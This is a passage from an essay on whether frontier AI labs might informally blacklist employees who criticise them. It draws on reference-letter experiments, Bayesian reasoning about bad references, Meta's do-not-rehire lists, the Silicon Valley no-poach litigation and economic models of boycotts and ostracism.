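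The letters also helped employers choose better, evidently because former employers knew something useful and new employers acted on it. The economists had given every job seeker a test of basic math and literacy, which employers never saw. Among applicants without a letter, a person who scored one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between two people) was 0.6 percentage points more likely to get a response. Among those with a letter, the difference was 2.6 points.

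Letters with top marks in every category did not help candidates, apparently because employers found them too good to be true, although the candidates who received them had done best on the test. This may help explain why managers like backchannel references. If every candidate brings glowing praise from people she chose, a manager learns little from it and can learn more from somebody else's unguarded opinion.

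The experiment's percentages are of little use for elite researchers. The employers in it knew almost nothing about the applicants, whereas Lab B can read Dana's papers and test her for hours. The experiment also could not measure the effect of a hostile reference. Only 31 percent of the job seekers who were asked to get a letter returned one, and they probably had better relations with their old employers than those who didn't. Job seekers can choose not to submit a bad letter, but a critic has no such choice about a phone call she doesn't know about.

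*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2013) came closer to measuring the effect of unfavorable information. In the experiment, 3,767 people on oDesk, an online freelance marketplace, offered to do data entry for $3 an hour or less. Pallais hired 952 of them at random and gave each a public rating from one to five. Half of those hired received a vague comment. In the other half, workers rated at least four received a detailed comment about their speed, accuracy, punctuality and ability to follow directions.

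Getting the job and a rating roughly tripled the earnings of inexperienced workers over the next two months. The improvement began only when the ratings became public, so employers were reacting to the information and not just to the fact that somebody had hired these workers. Detailed comments raised earnings further on average, but they hurt workers who had performed poorly. Research ethics rules prevented Pallais from posting detailed comments about anyone rated below four, so the harm came from lukewarm details about people whose overall rating was still good.

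A single employer's public remarks can therefore affect what strangers will pay someone. The same seems likely in a lab, at least for junior researchers, who also have short records. Such remarks probably matter much less for someone with ten years of well-known papers. But workers on oDesk could read their ratings, rate the employer in return and remove a comment they disliked. Dana can do none of this if Lab B hears about her in a private conversation.

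### How to weigh a bad reference

A sensible hiring manager asks how often good candidates get references like this one. If the manager knows a few figures, they can calculate an exact answer with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates who reach Lab B's reference stage, 80 are good, meaning the lab would be glad to have hired them. A fair-minded referee gives a bad reference to 10 percent of the good candidates and 50 percent of the poor ones, which comes to 8 good candidates and 10 poor ones. Of the 18 candidates with a bad reference, 8 are good, so a bad reference lowers the chance that Dana is good from 80 percent to 44 percent.

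A referee who resents critics may mark them down even when their work was good. If 80 of every 100 critics are good, and this referee gives a bad reference to 60 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the poor ones, then 48 good and 16 poor critics get a bad reference. A manager who knows about the resentment should conclude that Dana has a 48 in 64 chance of being good, or 75 percent. The bad reference lowers the manager's estimate only slightly, from 80 percent, because this referee gives one to most critics, whether good or poor.

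If the manager mistakes the resentful referee for a fair one, Dana's chance drops to 44 percent. That is a much larger drop than if the manager knew about the resentment, even though the referee says the same words on the phone in both cases.

Most managers would be somewhere in between. If Lab B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the referee resents critics, it should expect a bad reference for 20 percent of good critics and 56 percent of poor ones. Dana's bad reference then leaves a 59 percent chance that she is good, so even a mild suspicion of the referee recovers a good part of what she lost.

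| What Lab B believes about the referee | Good critics with a bad reference, per 100 critics | Poor critics with a bad reference, per 100 critics | Chance Dana is good after a bad reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 20% likely to resent critics | 16 | 11 | 59% |
| Certain to resent critics | 48 | 16 | 75% |

Dana's public post helps her because it gives Lab B a reason to suspect that a bad reference reflects a grudge. If she had complained only to her managers, Lab B might hear that she was difficult without learning about the complaint, and it would have no reason to discount the reference. Keeping criticism internal protects a researcher from strangers who dislike critics, but it can leave her more exposed to a former manager who resents the criticism.

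Knowing the motive does not fully restore Dana's chances. A fair referee would give favorable references to 72 good candidates and 10 poor ones, so a candidate with such a reference has an 88 percent chance of being good. Dana's chance is 75 percent, so if Lab B has a single opening and the two are otherwise equal, it should still choose the other candidate.

In a small circle, a manager can also mistake one person's opinion for several. Two bad references from fair, independent referees would reduce the chance that Dana is good to 14 percent. But if the second referee is only repeating the first, the chance is still 44 percent. A manager who hears the same story from three people may feel very sure of it even if only one of them ever worked with her. This mistake seems easy to make in a field with as much gossip as Aschenbrenner described.

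Labs sometimes discount a rival's bad opinion, as OpenAI did when it hired a researcher whom Thinking Machines had reportedly fired for unethical conduct. In a memo to staff, which Fortune quoted from a Bloomberg report, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo said that the researcher had told his boss on Monday he was considering leaving, and that she fired him on Wednesday. Simo also said that OpenAI had been working on the hire for several weeks. By OpenAI's account, then, the accusation came from an employer that was about to lose him, and OpenAI had already had time to form its own view. A critic whom no lab is recruiting would not have the benefit of such an earlier assessment.

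### Losing an offer when nobody has said anything

Lab B could also form a low opinion of Dana without speaking to anyone at Lab A. Suppose Lab A had dismissed her, rather than her resigning as in the original example. Lab B could then judge her by the dismissal, because Lab A knew her work far better than Lab B does and chose not to keep her.

In *Layoffs and Lemons* (1991), the economists Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz model a labor market in which a company knows how able its workers are and outsiders don't. When the company can choose whom to lay off, it lays off the weaker workers. Other employers know this, so they offer less to anyone it laid off. When a whole plant closes, strong and weak workers lose their jobs together, and outsiders have no reason to think badly of any of them. The model therefore predicts that people who lose their jobs in a closure will do better afterward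 than otherwise similar people who are laid off. Gibbons and Katz found this pattern in American surveys from 1984 and 1986, in which laid-off workers earned less in their next jobs and spent longer out of work than similar workers whose plants had closed.

If Lab A dismisses 2 percent of its good researchers and 10 percent of its poor ones, a poor researcher is five times as likely to be dismissed. This is the same ratio as for the fair referee, so the chance that Dana is good again falls from 80 percent to 44 percent, even without anyone commenting on her. If Lab A had closed her whole team, the chance would stay at about 80 percent. Lab B's reasoning would be right about most dismissed researchers, but wrong about Dana if Lab A really dismissed her for complaining.

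Lab B will probably ask Dana why her last job ended, and she can try to explain. Abel and colleagues interviewed more than 30 South African employers, who said they wanted to learn this from referees. If Dana signed an agreement not to disparage Lab A, she may have to answer evasively, and an interviewer could easily think she has something to hide. A lab can also give its own answer to every employer at once, as OpenAI did when it stated its reasons for dismissing three safety employees.

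Dismissal can stigmatize critics and non-critics alike, but people may also avoid a critic precisely because she reported something. Ernesto Reuben and Matt Stephenson tested this in a laboratory experiment described in *Nobody Likes a Rat* (2013). Participants could lie to earn more money, but were penalized if other members of their group reported them. When the groups stayed the same, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their members, they generally shunned people who had reported others, even if nobody in the group was lying. Dishonest groups could then form in which no one reported anything.

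The behavior of the honest groups is the most worrying part for someone like Dana, because it suggests that a team with nothing to hide might still prefer not to work with her. Perhaps people expect someone who has reported a serious matter to report trivial ones too, or don't want to feel watched. The experiment resembles the stage at which a lab's teams decide whom to accept, but its participants bring no scarce skills to the group. Lab B would give up a good researcher by shunning Dana, and it might also be able to talk to her about what happened.

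Employers can draw the opposite conclusion from the same complaint. Someone who risks her job to report skipped safety tests has shown that she notices problems and will tell her managers the truth. In the recorded talk, Warkov said safety is "a huge thing that we look for" when OpenAI speaks to candidates, and wanted applicants to be concerned about the safety of what the company builds. If a lab means this, it should treat a well-founded complaint as evidence in Dana's favor.

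What a lab infers from a complaint depends on whether it thinks good or poor researchers are more likely to complain. Suppose again that 80 percent of the researchers in a pool are good. A manager who has read Dana's post but called no one might believe that 30 percent of good researchers would have complained in her position, and only 10 percent of poor ones. The complaint then raises the manager's estimate of the chance that she is good to 92 percent. For a manager who has also read only the post but believes the reverse, the estimate falls to 57 percent.

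The details of the complaint can settle some of this disagreement. If Dana's post describes which tests her team skipped, safety researchers at Lab B can judge for themselves whether the tests mattered. If it only says vaguely that the culture is bad, they will probably rely on what they already thought about people who complain. But as with the signatories of the 2024 letter, a confidentiality agreement may keep her from giving the details.

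## Do-not-rehire lists and secret agreements between technology companies

Lab A may also record its opinion of Dana in writing. Recruiters can keep consulting a do-not-rehire list long after everyone who worked with her has left. She can still apply to other labs if only Lab A uses the list, so it matters a great deal whether companies share these decisions.

### Meta's lists

Business Insider's *Meta keeps 'block' lists of ex-employees* reported in March 2025 that Meta bars some former employees from coming back, including people with good performance records. Five former employees, two of them managers, described the system.

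A senior engineer whom Meta had laid off in 2022 applied for nearly 20 jobs there over the following year. The engineer had worked at Meta for more than four years, with good ratings and a recent promotion. Hiring managers repeatedly showed interest and set up a call with a recruiter, who then stopped replying. Eventually one manager explained that the recruiting team had forbidden any contact because the engineer was "ineligible for rehire". According to the engineer, a Meta lawyer confirmed that the company had no violation on file that might justify a block, but would not comment on the reason for it. Another manager said that even a vice president's approval would not lift the block.

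Two former managers said managers often had broad discretion over who went on the lists. One described "just filling out a form" and said it took minutes to mark someone's departure as "non-regrettable", meaning the company did not mind losing them.

Meta replied that it applies clear criteria to everyone who leaves, based on why they left, their last performance rating and other recent signs of performance. It said that "a single manager cannot unilaterally tag someone ineligible without support". A spokesperson also denied to Fortune that internal lists or a manager's discretion make people who leave in good standing ineligible for rehire.

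Meta and the former managers may disagree less than it seems. If a second person approves every form without checking it, no manager adds a name alone, but adding one still takes only minutes. Neither side said how often someone turns down a manager's request, which would help clarify this. Business Insider could not view a complete list or learn how many people were on one.

It is also unclear how unusual Meta's list is. Laszlo Bock, who ran personnel at Google from 2006 to 2016, wrote that he had sometimes heard an executive say never to rehire someone, but had "never seen a large scale, systematic approach like this", according to HR Grapevine's *Meta has an 'unheard of' block list for some ex-employees*. Consultants who spoke to Fortune thought such lists were fairly common and becoming more so. Google told the magazine it has no such list. Lawyers quoted by Morse (2025), in *Meta reportedly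 keeps 'do not hire' lists*, said the lists are legal in the United States unless they discriminate, for example by age or race.

Some uses of do-not-rehire lists are easy to defend. Meta put one man on a "Do Not Hire" list after a coworker accused him of stalking and harassing them for over a year, then took him back as a contractor by mistake.

These accounts concern rehiring and do not show that Meta punished critics. Business Insider did not report that any of the five had criticized the company before leaving. Jennifer Dulski, who runs a management software company, came closest to linking the lists to criticism when she told Fortune it was "possible that at some companies" speaking out against policies could get someone listed. Her guess is reasonable for employers in general, but she gave no example.

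The accounts don't show Meta sharing names with its competitors either, but it did share some with staffing agencies. Agencies approached two people whom Meta had laid off about contract jobs there, then told them they were ineligible. One complained that Meta had given the information to the agency "but not to me". An agency has to know whom its client will accept, but if it also recruits for other technology companies, its staff could remember the name. Business Insider described no case of this. Another consultant told Fortune that employers now keep such lists in "shared databases", but didn't name any employers that share one.

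### The Silicon Valley no-poach agreements

During Bock's first years at Google, the company kept a different kind of list, of employers whose workers its recruiters were not to approach. Some of these employers had promised in return not to approach Google's workers.

In a no-poach agreement, employers agree not to recruit or hire each other's staff. Eight companies made at least seven of these agreements from at least 2005 to 2009. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al.; Proposed Final Judgment* (2010) covers five of them. The department brought separate cases over the other two, and Courthouse News and The Hill's *DOJ slaps eBay for 'no poach' personnel tactics* report their terms.

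| Companies | Start | What the government alleged they had agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Lucasfilm and Pixar | Before Apple's agreements | No cold calls, notice of job offers to each other's staff, limits on counteroffers |
| Apple and Adobe | By May 2005 | No cold calls in either direction |
| Apple and Google | By 2006 | No cold calls in either direction |
| eBay and Intuit | 2006 | No recruiting in either direction; for a time, eBay would not hire anyone from Intuit |
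| Apple and Pixar | By April 2007 | No cold calls in either direction |
| Google and Intuit | June 2007 | Google would not cold-call Intuit's staff |
| Google and Intel | By September 2007 | No cold calls in either direction |

A cold call is any direct approach, including an email, to another company's employee who has not applied for a job. Under most of the agreements, an engineer at Apple could still apply to Google. But people who are content with their jobs often don't look for new ones, and they learn from a recruiter's call what they could earn elsewhere, which they may then tell their colleagues. The Justice Department noted that several of the companies received an extraordinary number of applications and still cold-called engineers to fill certain positions.

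### How executives made and enforced the agreements

The best account of how the agreements worked comes from *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, a lawsuit that employees later brought. The federal judge, Lucy Koh (2014), set out emails and sworn testimony from the executives involved and found strong evidence that Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, was a central figure, and perhaps the central one.

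Jobs obtained at least one no-solicitation agreement by threatening to recruit from the other company. In May 2005, he complained to Adobe's chief executive, Bruce Chizen, that Adobe was recruiting from Apple. Chizen answered that he thought their agreement covered only senior staff. Jobs replied that he would tell Apple's recruiters they were free to approach everyone else at Adobe. Chizen had worried that without a deal Jobs would "deliberately poach Adobe just to prove a point", and he gave in at once. The next day, Adobe told its recruiters not to solicit any Apple employees.

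Google had a similar experience when it tried to hire from the team behind Apple's web browser. Its co-founder Sergey Brin told colleagues that Jobs had warned him, "if you hire a single one of these people that means war". Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, stopped the recruiting, and Apple's head of personnel told her recruiters to put Google on their "hands-off" list.

The companies then policed one another. Apple complained about Google's recruiting in February 2006 and March 2007, and both times Google investigated and reported back. In 2007, Jobs forwarded a message that a Google recruiter had sent to an Apple employee. Google fired the recruiter within the hour to make a "public example" of the case. Schmidt emailed Jobs to apologize, and Jobs forwarded the email to an Apple personnel official, adding only a smiley face. Schmidt also promised Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini,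 that he would fire any recruiter who had called into Intel. Pixar told its personnel staff to keep records proving they had not recruited from Apple.

The companies did not tell their employees about these agreements. When a colleague asked Schmidt about sharing Google's do-not-call list with competitors, he said he preferred that it be shared verbally because he didn't want "a paper trail over which we can be sued later". Otellini described his agreement with Schmidt as an unsigned handshake and added, "I would not like this broadly known." The employees' lawyers later obtained the emails containing these remarks.

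The main motive was to hold down pay. Edward Catmull, Pixar's president, testified that recruiting from one another "messes up the pay structure". George Lucas said that his company could not afford a bidding war. Meg Whitman, then chief executive of eBay, complained to Schmidt that Google was driving up salaries across Silicon Valley, and a year later Google put eBay on its do-not-call list.

In one case, Apple's objections went beyond cold calls to the hiring of particular people. In 2006, Google wanted to open an engineering center in Paris around Jean-Marie Hullot, a current or former Apple engineer. A Google executive asked Jobs for permission to hire him, and Jobs agreed. Two weeks later, Google asked about four of Hullot's colleagues. Three had already left Apple, and the fourth had given notice. Jobs replied, "We'd strongly prefer that you not hire these guys." Google hired none of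 them for the center and abandoned the plan.

Two companies refused to take part. Edward Colligan, the head of the device maker Palm, told Jobs that his proposal was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal", and that Palm could not turn people away simply because they worked for Apple. Jobs replied that Apple had much more money than Palm for a patent lawsuit. In 2008, after Facebook had been calling Google's engineers, a Google adviser suggested seeking a "truce". Facebook (now Meta) declined. Google kept losing people to Facebook, and this forced it to raise pay despite its agreements with other companies. In 2010 it gave all its salaried employees a 10 percent raise and $1,000 in cash.

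### Discovery and settlements

The Justice Department began to uncover the agreements in early 2009, and the press reported its investigation that June. The economist Matthew Gibson wrote in an opinion piece, *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (IZA World of Labor, 2022), that a whistleblower had alerted the department. The department said only that its cases arose from a larger investigation into hiring by technology companies. If Gibson is right, the agreements stayed secret for about four years, until someone disclosed them.

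Tessler (2010), in *Tech companies settle DOJ hiring inquiry*, reported that investigators were looking at whether the promises were part of the companies' real business partnerships. A limited promise can make sense in a joint project, because neither partner wants to lose the engineers it lends to the other. But these agreements had no end date and covered all employees, including those not involved in any joint project. The Justice Department concluded that the partnerships could not justify them.

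Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar settled with the department in September 2010 without admitting guilt. The settlement barred them for five years from making such agreements or pressing other companies to adopt them. The government did not seek damages. Lucasfilm settled that December. eBay settled in May 2014 and agreed to pay California $3.75 million. It admitted no wrongdoing and, according to the Lincoln Daily News, maintained that its policy had been "acceptable and legal".

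The larger payments came from the employees' lawsuit. Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit settled first, for a total of $20 million. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe then offered $324.5 million, which Koh rejected in August 2014 as too low. The first three companies accounted for 5 percent of the affected employees' wages and the other four for 95 percent, so at the same rate the four would owe 19 times as much, or $380 million. The four then raised their offer to $415 million, which Koh approved in 2015. The average payment to the 64,466 employees covered was about $5,770. Disney later paid $100 million to settle a related lawsuit by animation workers, according to *Anticompetitive Employment*, an article in a business law journal.

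Because all the companies settled, no jury decided whether the agreements added up to one conspiracy. The single-conspiracy claim was a weakness in the employees' case because several pairs of the companies had no agreement with each other. The executives' emails and testimony leave much less doubt that the individual agreements existed. To gather this evidence, the employees' lawyers reviewed more than 3.2 million pages of documents and took part in nearly 100 depositions.

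### The effect on salaries

*Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) estimates how much the agreements lowered pay. Gibson used salaries that workers reported to Glassdoor to compare pay at the colluding companies with pay at other technology companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, before and after the 2009 investigation. He adjusted for differences between employers and between jobs.

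To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that similar engineers earned $94,400 at the colluding companies and $100,000 elsewhere while the agreements lasted, and that both groups earned $105,000 a few years after the agreements ended. Pay rose by about 11 percent at the colluding companies and by 5 percent elsewhere, where the rise might reflect inflation or a better economy. If nothing else affected the two groups differently, the agreements had lowered pay by 5.6 percent, and the extra rise at the colluding companies came as that effect wore off.

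Gibson's study, published in The Economic Journal, also put the pay loss at 5.6 percent. *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*, a summary from the Upjohn Institute, which supported his research, puts the loss at around $28,000 per affected worker over five years. Stock bonuses and job satisfaction were lower too. IZA's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (2022), which covers an earlier version of the study with a slightly smaller estimate, adds that salaries caught up with those at the comparison companies by 2012.

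The main assumption is that pay at both groups of companies would otherwise have moved together. Google's 10 percent raise in 2010 may conflict with this, because Google gave it in response to Facebook, which had never joined the agreements. If Facebook was drawing more people from Google than from Amazon or Microsoft, some of the catch-up in pay might have happened anyway, and the 5.6 percent estimate would be too high.

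There is also reason to think Gibson's estimate is too low. *No-Poach Agreements* (Gottfries and Jarosch, 2026) models a market in which employers raise pay partly to keep others from luring their workers away. When two out of ten employers stop recruiting from each other, pay falls by almost 5 percent across the market, including at the eight that made no agreement. If something similar happened in Silicon Valley, the agreements also lowered pay at the companies Gibson used for comparison. If they lowered it by 2 percent, for example, the true effect at the colluding companies would be about 7.5 percent.

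The workers in Gibson's study earned an average salary of $93,158 in 2009 dollars, and 31 percent had a graduate degree. Their high salaries did not protect them from employers who cooperated with each other, which is some reason to doubt that frontier researchers' much larger pay packages would protect them. Frontier researchers are harder to replace, though, so a lab would give up more by not competing for them.

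The companies paid much less in settlements than they had saved. The Upjohn Institute estimates that workers lost at least $3.1 billion in total, about seven times the $435 million that seven of the companies paid to settle the employees' claims. The companies had risked paying far more, because a court would have tripled any damages a jury awarded.

### From holding down pay to excluding critics

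The case is good evidence that competing technology companies can secretly coordinate on hiring, even when each could gain by breaking the agreement. Senior executives took part personally, and some continued after noticing the legal risk. This makes a hiring agreement between labs hard to dismiss as far-fetched.

The technology companies made their secret agreements to keep employees they valued, whereas a blacklist keeps out people employers don't want. Their do-not-call lists named companies, while the list that British construction firms shared named individual workers. An agreement against hiring critics would also be harder to enforce. When Google recruited an engineer from Apple, Apple lost an employee and had an obvious reason to complain. If Lab B hires a critic who has already left Lab A, Lab A loses nobody and would need another reason to object. Lab B would also save far less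 money by going along than the technology companies saved by not competing for tens of thousands of employees.

The Paris episode is the closest the case comes to blacklisting. Apple sent a short email that kept identifiable people out of jobs at another company, after most of them had left Apple. Koh's account does not suggest that any of them had criticized Apple, and it covers only one other employer. It does show that blocking hires can take little effort when one chief executive wants to stay on good terms with another.

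A no-poach agreement could also unintentionally hurt critics. Suppose Dana still works at Lab A and wants to move before she complains. If she has a 30 percent chance at each of four other labs, she has a 76 percent chance of at least one offer. If Lab A has agreements with two of them that rule out hiring its staff, as eBay's agreement with Intuit did for a time, her chance falls to 51 percent, and she may decide to keep quiet. An agreement that banned only cold calls would do less damage, because she could still apply.

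None of the documented agreements was between frontier labs. They ended before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed, although Google, which took part in several, now owns DeepMind. The labs' open competition for researchers since 2025 is fairly strong evidence against a general no-poach agreement among the largest of them, but much weaker evidence against an agreement between two particular labs. In 2007, for example, Brin promised a counteroffer within one hour to any Google employee who had an offer from Facebook, while Google was keeping its promises to Apple and Intel.

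A deal between AI companies could also restrict hiring for legitimate reasons. The 2010 settlement allowed its six companies to include no-recruitment promises in mergers, investments and joint projects if the deal reasonably needed them. In a written contract for a joint project, the promise had to identify the project, cover only employees expected to work on it directly, and have a definite end. Each company could also decide on its own not to hire from another, if it did not pressure others to do the same. These terms bound only those six companies and have since expired, but they are still useful for judging a licensing or investment deal between labs. A promise not to recruit a dozen engineers during a one-year project would be unremarkable, while one that covered every researcher at both labs, with no end date, would be very similar to what Apple and Google agreed.

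## Why a rival lab would refuse or hire a critic

The main objection to the idea that labs blacklist critics is that an agreement to turn them away would cost its members money. If Lab A has driven out a good researcher for complaining, Lab B can hire her without a bidding war, and perhaps for less than she is worth. Economists have a well-known version of this argument. The no-poach agreements between technology companies were different because the companies saved money by not recruiting each other's engineers.

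### Becker's argument

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker treated prejudice as a cost to the employer. A summary from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) gives the example of employers who dislike hiring women and instead hire equally skilled men at higher pay. An employer without that prejudice can hire the women, produce at lower cost and eventually drive the others out of business.

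Critics could benefit in the same way. Suppose a researcher with a clean record costs $2 million a year, and an equally good critic, who has few other offers, would accept $1.5 million. Lab B would save $500,000 a year on every critic it hired. If other labs noticed, they would start bidding too, and critics' pay would rise until the difference disappeared. Critics are also few, so one willing lab with enough openings could employ all of them.

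The labs' demand for talent makes this a strong objection. Nolan likened the AI talent market to a professional sports draft. Google once paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his team from the startup Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

Becker made an exception for companies that face little competition for customers, which can keep discriminating indefinitely because they have spare profit to spend on it. In *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske tested this on American factories. Among factories with a lot of market power, those that employed more women were more profitable, which suggests that the others were giving up profit because they preferred to employ men. There was no such pattern among factories with little market power. But over five years, the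 economists found little sign that discriminating employers grew more slowly or were taken over more often.

Frontier labs compete hard for customers, so they don't fit Becker's exception very well, and his argument gives them a good reason to hire critics. But a lab that refuses critics probably won't suffer much, because there are so few of them. If a lab with 5,000 employees turns Dana away, it gives up one worker in 5,000, and no competitor will put it out of business over that.

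### When a boycott can hold

An agreement can survive even if each member would gain by breaking it, provided that the others would punish whoever did. Suppose Lab B gains once by hiring a critic, and the other labs then make it pay some amount every year. The boycott holds if:

one-time gain ≤ d / (1 − d) × yearly loss

Here d is what a dollar next year is worth to Lab B today. If d is 0.90, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents, a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents, and so on. These amounts add up to $9, so losing $1 million a year forever is as bad as losing $9 million now. If hiring Dana would bring in $10 million, Lab B hires her and the boycott fails. If d is 0.95, the same yearly loss is as bad as losing $19 million now, so Lab B turns her away. Lab B's decision changes at a d of about 0.91.

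The gain in this formula is how much better Dana is than the next candidate, which may be a small part of her total value to the lab. A boycott is therefore much easier to keep up against an ordinary researcher than against a star.

The value of d depends on both the interest rate and how likely the arrangement is to last. If the interest rate is 5 percent and the labs have a 95 percent chance each year of continuing to cooperate, d is about 0.905. The most that Lab B would give up is then $9.5 million, so it hires Dana. If the chance is 98 percent, the limit rises to $14 million and Lab B refuses her. I expect the true chance to be fairly low in an industry where new labs keep appearing and leaders change.

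The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* notes that Demis Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026. An informal agreement between two executives may end when either one leaves their job.

The formula also assumes a yearly loss, but someone would have to impose it. Steve Jobs could threaten to recruit from companies that recruited from Apple. Frontier labs already recruit from each other, so the same threat from Lab A would have little effect. Lab A could pull out of a joint project or get a shared investor to complain, but this might hurt Lab A as much as Lab B. Lab C has even less reason to act, because it lost nothing when Lab B hired Dana. In *The Evolution of Norms*, Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak raise the general question of why a third party would punish someone for what they did to another.

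### Making outcasts of those who break ranks

Lab C might refuse to hire the critic because it would be punished too if it did. *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) models caste this way. Custom reserves skilled jobs for a dominant caste. A company could profit by giving a skilled job to an able person from another caste, but anyone who bought from that company would become an outcast, so it would lose its customers. Customers stay away even if they have no prejudice themselves, because they expect everyone else to shun them if they don't.

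If everybody believes that people who break a custom will be punished, nobody ever has to carry out the punishment, and the custom can last for a long time even if most people dislike it. It breaks down if enough people defy it together that they can get by trading with one another.

Akerlof's chain of punishment would work among labs only if Lab B feared losing Lab C's business, and Lab C feared losing Lab D's. But labs earn most of their money from outside customers, who have no reason to care where Dana works. The model also implies that no lab would dare to hire a known critic, but some critics have gone to rival labs. It seems more plausible for a village, where people depend on their neighbors for almost everything.

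Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied how a community can keep people honest when they keep changing partners. In one of his examples, people know only what has happened to them personally. Someone who has been cheated starts cheating everyone else, and the fear of setting this off keeps people honest. This method would work very badly for a blacklist because it punishes the innocent along with the guilty.

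Kandori's other main result fits better. Each person carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, which changes with their conduct according to fixed rules. A community with such labels can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members. Among labs, Lab B would get a bad label for hiring a critic. The others would easily notice the hire if she were senior, since it would appear on LinkedIn and in the press. But they would also have to know she was a critic. If Dana complained only to her managers, Lab C would see nothing wrong with Lab B hiring her unless Lab A told it about her complaints.

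### Why Lab A might keep quiet

Lab A may not want to explain. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) asked whether victims have a reason to report the people who cheat them. In their simplest example, Ann, Bob and Carol meet in pairs at random times, and at each meeting both choose how much effort to make. An effort of *a* lowers the payoff of the person who makes it by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both make the same effort, each comes out ahead by *a*. A person who makes no effort while the other works gains a + a², but loses that partner's cooperation from then on.

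Suppose each pair meets once a year on average and future gains lose value at 10 percent a year. If only the victim punishes a cheat, the most effort a pair can sustain is 10. Cheating is then worth 10 + 100 = 110, the same as honest work, which brings 10 today and 100 in the future. If Carol automatically found out whenever Ann cheated Bob, Ann would risk losing both partners, and all three could sustain an effort of 20.

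Now suppose that Carol finds out only if Bob tells her. All three have been working at an effort of 13, and Ann cheats Bob. If he tells Carol, they both shun Ann forever. Bob and Carol then each have only one partner left to lose, so they can sustain an effort of only 10, which is worth 110 to Bob. If he keeps quiet, Carol will go on working at 13, and he can cheat her for a gain of 13 + 169 = 182, so he does better by hiding what Ann did. Ali and Miller prove that, for this reason, permanent ostracism can't sustain more cooperation than victims could by punishing cheats on their own.

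Forgiveness helps solve the problem. If Ann will eventually be welcome again, Bob would risk his future work with her by cheating Carol, so he has more reason to tell the truth. Ali and Miller show that temporary ostracism works better than permanent ostracism if people are patient enough or the group is large enough, though their general proof needs at least four members.

A boycott of critics could have the same problem. If Lab A discovers that Lab B has hired someone they had both promised to avoid, telling Lab C may shrink the agreement to two labs and leave it hardly worth keeping. If Lab A says nothing, it can quietly hire the best of Lab C's critics while Lab C goes on refusing Lab A's. A simpler reason for Lab A to stay silent is that complaining about the hire might require telling a competitor that Dana had accused it of skipping safety tests.

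This is less of an obstacle when the critic is famous. Ali and Miller point out that permanent ostracism does work if everyone knows when people have met and those involved can prove what happened, because keeping quiet would then look suspicious. Everyone can see when a lab hires a famous critic, so nobody has to report it. Under the model, a boycott of internal critics therefore looks especially fragile.

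Forgiveness would also weaken a boycott by shortening the punishment. In the earlier example with a d of 0.95, punishing Lab B forever cost it $19 million. Punishing it for only ten years would cost it about $7.6 million, so hiring Dana for a gain of $10 million would be worthwhile again.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case of such a boycott concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean. They relied on agents in distant ports to sell their goods, and an agent could easily pocket some of the money. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), the economic historian Avner Greif used letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue to argue that the merchants told one another about dishonest agents and that all of them, including those who had lost nothing, then refused to employ those agents.

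In Greif's account, merchants avoid hiring known cheats purely out of self-interest, so nobody has to punish a merchant who hires one. An agent with a good reputation who cheats will lose both his current job and his chances of working for any other merchant. A known cheat has already lost those chances, so he has less to lose by cheating again, and a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

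Historians disagree about whether the traders worked this way. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reexamined the letters and concluded that the merchants used courts and that there was little evidence of collective boycotts. Greif replied that courts played only a marginal role in keeping agents honest. The traders are therefore weak evidence that boycotts work in practice, but Greif's reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on who is right about the letters.

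### Avoiding critics without an agreement

Dana is a little like the agent with a bad name. A researcher who has never criticized a lab would risk both her job and her welcome at other labs by doing so, whereas Dana, if other labs already avoid her, has only her job to lose. Lab B might reasonably think she is more likely to speak out again, and turn her down. That leaves her with even fewer alternatives, so Lab C has more reason to worry about the same thing. But unlike an agent who steals for money, someone who reports skipped safety tests may be following her conscience and not consider these risks at all.

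Lab B can work out whether Dana is worth the risk without talking to another lab. Suppose public criticism from an employee would cost it $20 million in lost business, legal fees and staff who quit. It thinks the chance of this is 1 percent for an ordinary researcher and 10 percent for Dana. Hiring her therefore adds an expected cost of 9 percent of $20 million, or $1.8 million. Lab B rejects her if she is worth $1 million more to it than the next candidate, but hires her if she is worth $10 million more. If Lab B runs its tests properly and expects criticism to cost only $5 million, the added expected cost falls to $450,000 and it hires her in both cases.

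If every lab makes a similar calculation, they will all refuse her, even without a punishment or a high d. Becker's argument is also weaker here, because a prejudiced employer pays for something that does its business no good, whereas Lab B believes it is avoiding a loss. If Lab B is right, competition gives it more reason to refuse critics, but if it overestimates the risk, a less cautious lab can profit by hiring them.

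Employers may also avoid someone because they expect others to. *Discrimination as Focal Point* (Kaushik Basu, 2017) argues that free markets can produce discrimination by race, caste or gender even without prejudice. These traits become focal points, meaning that people settle on them without discussion because they stand out, and competition does not eliminate the discrimination. A famous resignation letter also stands out, and Lab B's managers might have no objection to Dana themselves but assume that their teams or business partners would. This extends Basu's idea, and nobody seems to have tested it by sending labs matching applications from critics and non-critics.

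### Which critics labs would fear most

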